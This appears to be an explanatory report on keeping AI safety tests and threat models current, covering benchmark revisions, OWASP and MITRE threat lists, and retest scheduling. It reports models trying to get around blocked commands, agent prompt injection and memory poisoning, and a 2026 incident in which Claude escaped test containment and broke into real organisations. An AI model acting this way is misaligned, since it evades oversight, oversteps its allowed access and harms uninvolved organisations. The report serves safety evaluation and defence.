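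Small revisions to a safety test may not change how models rank. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of several tests it had used for Astra's release on 3 September. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the update, while Astra never did on either. The gap between the two models was large enough that a small revision was unlikely to reverse it.

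Switching to a different test is riskier, even if both tests are current. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four tests of agent safety, though a few runs could not finish. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), no better than chance. The tests cover different risks, such as obeying harmful requests and falling for prompt injections, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. A developer who switches tests may therefore conclude that a model's safety has changed when only the risks being tested have.

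### Telling a harder test from a worse model

Keeping some old items in the new version of a test helps to separate changes in the model from changes in the test. Suppose an older model passes 90 of a test's 100 items. The developers then replace half of the items, and a new model passes only 78. Comparing the two models on the 50 retained items helps show whether the drop comes from the new model or the new items.

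| Items (illustrative) | Passed by older model | Passed by new model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kept in both versions | 44 | 46 |
| 50 retired | 46 | not run |
| 50 added | not run | 32 |
| Published score | 90% | 78% |

The published score fell by 12 points, but on the items in both versions it rose from 88% to 92%. If the new model had improved by the same 4 points on the whole of the old test, it would have scored 94%. It scored 78% on the new version, so the harder items account for about 16 points:

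−12 = +4 (better model) − 16 (harder items)

With only 50 shared items, the estimate is rough. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the true change on such items could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 16. The shared items make a real 12-point decline unlikely, but they don't prove that the new model is better. A larger shared set would narrow the range.

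The items shared by both versions of the test are also the most likely to have leaked or influenced training. Running the older model on the added items helps show whether the new model has really improved. If the older model passes 25 of them and the new model passes 32, that supports a real improvement. If the older model passes 36, the new model did worse on unfamiliar items, and its gain on the shared ones may come from having seen them before. Keeping part of the shared set private reduces this risk. The check is possible only until the developer shuts down the older model.

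Running the same model on both versions of a test can show how much the test has changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this for a test of office tasks after correcting its errors. GPT-4 scored 49% on the 2024 version and 57% on the corrected one, though only about 8% of the tasks had a new answer or wording, or about 14% counting changes to the grading. Under *AusClinBench*'s rules, when a version changes how some items are scored, its results are comparable only with those from the same version or from later ones that only add models.

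*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compares successive models only on cases that both could complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 shared 719 such cases, each run four times. In 227 of them, Opus 4.6 had at least one safety failure and Opus 4.8 had none, while the reverse happened in seven. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a smaller improvement over GPT-5.5. In the 465 cases where both GPT models had at least one safety failure, the average failure rate fell only from 93.6% to 89.0%.

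Keeping the scenarios fixed can also show that a newer model is less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested pairs of older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five lines and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large to be due to chance. Those increases could have come from a harder test if the scenarios had changed between the two models.

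## When should threat models be revised and released models retested?

A released model can need retesting even though its weights haven't changed. Repeating the old tests would mostly give the old results, but those results describe the model as people used it at the time. Better prompts and software can make the same weights more capable, new permissions increase the damage a mistake can do, and attackers keep learning what works. Any of these changes can also leave the developer's threat model out of date. A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what means, and developers use it to decide what to test.

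### How the same weights can do more

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing the developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ performs without it, then

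compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics after its developers taught it to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing as training Toolformer.

Toolformer changed the model's weights, at roughly 0.1% of the original training cost. Other techniques don't change the weights, so they also work on a frozen model.

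| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one language test, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Agent software that lets the model plan, act and learn from its mistakes | Above 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |

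Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one test doesn't mean the model improved as much at everything else, and nobody knows how far the gains add up when combined. The models they covered are now very old. Many newer ones reason step by step by default, so their release tests already include the gain from doing so, but people keep improving agent software long after a model's release.

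In the 2026 retrieval experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, one model's rate of correct answers to harmful questions more than tripled once it had documents containing the answers. A release test without documents would therefore have greatly understated what a user with a search tool could get from the model.

Since many people can find and apply such techniques cheaply, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means protecting models before they reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that models become dangerous when trained with 100 units of computing, and that the developer expects users to find techniques that improve a model as much as five times the training computing would. The developer should then protect every model trained with 20 units or more. If someone later finds a technique equivalent to ten times the training computing,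 models trained with 10 to 20 units need protection too, so the developer has to reassess them even though nobody has altered them.

### What successive threat lists added

Public lists of threats give some idea of how expert opinion has changed. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, ranks the ten most serious security risks for applications built on language models. The first edition, published on 1 August 2023, already included "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs (OWASP, 2023). In its example, a malicious email causes a personal assistant program to send spam. The edition also listed the use of deprecated, unmaintained models as a supply chain weakness.

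The table shows how some rankings changed. The 2025 ranks come from Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* and the 2026 ranks from SC Media.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Other software accepting a model's output unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |
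| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Weaknesses in the stored data that retrieval searches | – | 8 | 9 |

In 2023, OWASP ranked excessive agency eighth, near the bottom of its list. Three years later, as agentic use spread, it ranked the risk third. A company that copied the 2023 ranking into its threat model would have listed the risk but probably given it too little attention.

The 2026 edition, which OWASP published on 4 August, was also the first to compare the experts' ranking with real incidents, of which there were thousands according to OWASP (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend against it heavily, so few successful attacks reach a public database. The counts would also be low if the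 experts had overrated the risk, but Gray Swan's tests favour OWASP's explanation, since injections still worked against models released this year. Misinformation, by contrast, ranks only seventh although it is among the most common risks in the incident data.

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name its ten entries:

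- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

They write that none of these risks is theoretical, but their announcement names a specific incident for only six. It gives none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust.

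MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a more detailed catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. That month's additions included poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and sending stolen data out through its tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

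The first update of 2026 covered what agents do for their users in more detail. Zenity, a company that sells protection for agents and contributed to the update, describes new entries for using an agent's tools to collect passwords or destroy data, and for "AI agent clickbait", web pages built to make a browsing agent click or run something harmful. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers attackers who alter a harmless tool that an agent already uses, including tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. MITRE's general catalogue of cyberattacks has also begun to change, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the main additions in its October release.

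The ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques can grow without attacks becoming more common, so since September 2025 it has given each technique one of three labels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A developer could reasonably add a feasible technique to its next scheduled test and treat a newly realized one as a reason to test at once.

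### How long a threat waits to be listed

Three cases give a rough estimate of how long a threat takes to appear on a list after it is first described in writing. OWASP's 2023 list cites a February 2023 research paper on indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in web pages and other outside material. Zenity launched a catalogue of attacks on generative AI in October 2024. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* announced in March 2025 that MITRE had adopted eight techniques and four sub-techniques from the catalogue. OWASP began publishing documents on agent threats in February 2025.

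| Threat | First written account | Listing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Research paper, February 2023 | First OWASP list, August 2023 | 5 to 6 months |
| Attacks in Zenity's catalogue | October 2024 | ATLAS, March 2025 | About 5 months |
| Threats to agents | OWASP's own documents, February 2025 | OWASP's agent list, December 2025 | About 10 months |

Three cases can't establish a typical delay, and all of them concern threats that eventually reached a list. The starting dates may also be too late, because attackers can use a method before anyone describes it. On the other hand, defenders could read the earlier documents as soon as they were published. OWASP had no list before August 2023, so the first delay partly reflects the time needed to create one.

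A threat model can become outdated within a few months, while the AI model it covers is still in use. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, came out about two weeks before OWASP's list for agents. An operator who wrote a threat model for it on release day would have found excessive agency sixth in OWASP's ranking at the time. Unless the operator revises that threat model, it will include neither the agent list nor the 2026 ranking by the time Claude Opus 4.5 retires in January 2027.

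MITRE has tried to publish threat information sooner. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the ATLAS catalogue now comes out monthly and that MITRE has produced its first rapid response report, a faster way to analyse a major incident and tell defenders about it. The same project also added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Companies that use the catalogue now have to check it for relevant changes much more often.

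### An assumption that changed after July 2026

Anthropic revised part of its threat model because of an event at another company. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. That same day, it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents.

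The search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had detected the intrusion. The search also missed or did not cover a fourth incident, from January.

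Before July, a test environment with only fictional targets seemed low-risk because it contained nothing real to steal or damage. Anthropic now says that an advanced agent is a substantial threat in itself, even without access to sensitive information, and that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. The company's rule is to run these tests without the usual classifiers, so that it can measure what the underlying model can do. The classifiers would have blocked this behaviour, so tests without them rely on the environment to contain the model.

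The company plans to monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them, and check the work of outside suppliers more rigorously. It also lists easier precautions that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet before a run and telling the model which systems are in scope.

Both companies then interrupted some of their work. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, a summary that software generated from news reports, describes this too broadly as a temporary halt in training. It also mentions stronger security and organisational changes at Anthropic. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares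 its latest models for release.

### How long a failure waits for the next test

Suppose a developer tests a released model every T months, and a new failure becomes possible at a random time t after the last test. The failure then waits T − t months for the next one. If every moment is equally likely, the average wait is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2

Yearly tests leave a failure undiscovered for six months on average, six-monthly tests for three months, and monthly tests for about two weeks.

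Irregular checks do worse than their average interval suggests, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. For gaps of length g₁, g₂ and so on, the average wait is

Σ gᵢ² / (2 Σ gᵢ)

MITRE ATLAS lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, including any that changed only the website. The gaps range from one to seven months and average 3.1. The formula gives an average wait of 2.1 months, compared with 1.5 months if the wait were simply half the average gap. A strictly monthly schedule would cut the average wait to half a month.

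These figures assume that the next test always finds the failure. If each test has only a chance d of finding it, independently of earlier tests, the average wait becomes

T × (1/d − 1/2)

A failure goes undetected for an average of 7.3 months with a thorough yearly test that finds 90% of failures, and for 10.5 months with a quick quarterly test that finds 25%. These averages are too low for a fixed set of prompts, because a test that doesn't cover the failure will miss it every time.

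Testing after particular events can shorten the wait without a tighter schedule. Suppose that half of all failures come with a public warning and that the developer tests for them within two weeks. With yearly tests for the rest, the average wait is roughly

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 6 = 3.25 months

This is close to the three months that testing every six months would achieve, and it requires fewer routine tests. The result depends on an invented figure for the share of failures that come with a warning, which nobody has measured.

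The schedule's start date also matters. A yearly test of Claude Opus 4.5, counted from its release, would fall on 24 November 2026, the day after Anthropic announced the model's retirement.

### Which rules require another look

Developers' frameworks have used both schedules and events to decide when to retest models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capabilities. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to retest after a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. The time limits reflect the problem that Davidson and colleagues described, since they allow for improvements made without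 a new training run. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 2024 intervals can't be taken as its current commitments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on events. It applied to an existing model when OpenAI significantly changed how it offered the model, such as by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, so that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably applied. This covers new access well, but it is less clear whether it covers a new jailbreak or a better agent program that somebody else has written, because OpenAI would have changed nothing.

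The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rules for released models. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, is binding but focuses on what developers publish and report.

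| | EU code of practice | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review of the company's framework | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| Regular update on a particular model | Every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | None for an unchanged model |
| Events that require an update on a model | Material changes in its capabilities, tools or use, serious incidents, or anything else that undermines the earlier safety case | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
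| Are unchanged released models covered? | Yes | Mainly through incident reports, normally due within 15 days |

The EU code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) haven't changed since the last report. A model with the same weights in the same product could qualify, even though attackers have had another six months to study it. The company would still have to update its report if it had reasonable grounds to believe that new attacks had materially undermined its safety case. But someone would first have to notice the attacks, and regular reviews are meant to ensure that this happens.

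California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. These reports could reveal a problem in a model that staff have used for a long time. However, this is a reporting duty, and the act does not set an interval for repeating a particular safety test on a released model.

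### The case against frequent retesting

Frequent testing costs computing and staff time that a developer could spend on better safeguards. It also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer checks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem. The chance of at least one false alarm in a round is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Monthly retesting would produce 2.4 false alarms a year on average, compared with 0.2 for yearly retesting. If each false alarm delays a product or takes a week to investigate, staff may start to ignore the warnings.

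Tests can also cause harm. At the rate Anthropic found, another 10,000 cybersecurity runs would include about 0.4 that broke into a real organisation. The risk should be lower now that the company knows about the open connection, and four of the six runs came from a single exercise. Still, scheduling dangerous tests without checking their containment would be a poor way to reduce risk.

The strongest objection to scheduled retesting is that the developer may learn nothing from another round. If the weights, prompts, tools and grader are unchanged, any difference between the results of two rounds is due to chance. A company can meet a target of retesting every six months this way and never find out about attacks invented since the first round.

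Supporters of frequent testing can accept most of this and still reject a long fixed interval. A developer can run a small set of current attacks often and keep the full assessment for a new tool, a serious incident or a worrying result. The EU code takes a similar approach, with lighter evaluations at set trigger points and a fuller assessment when there is reason for one. False alarms are also manageable if the developer repeats a failed check on new prompts before acting. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless result fails twice is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and monthly testing would produce a confirmed false alarm about once in 40 years. A faulty grader would make the same mistake both times, so a person needs to read the responses behind some alarms.

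Revising threat models and retesting models only in response to events would save more money, but the July incidents show the risk. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published a report, and the organisations that Claude had broken into hadn't noticed. If OpenAI hadn't published, Anthropic might have gone on running the same exercises. Regular checks protect against events that nobody reports, and they can be fairly infrequent if the developer also acts quickly on reported ones.
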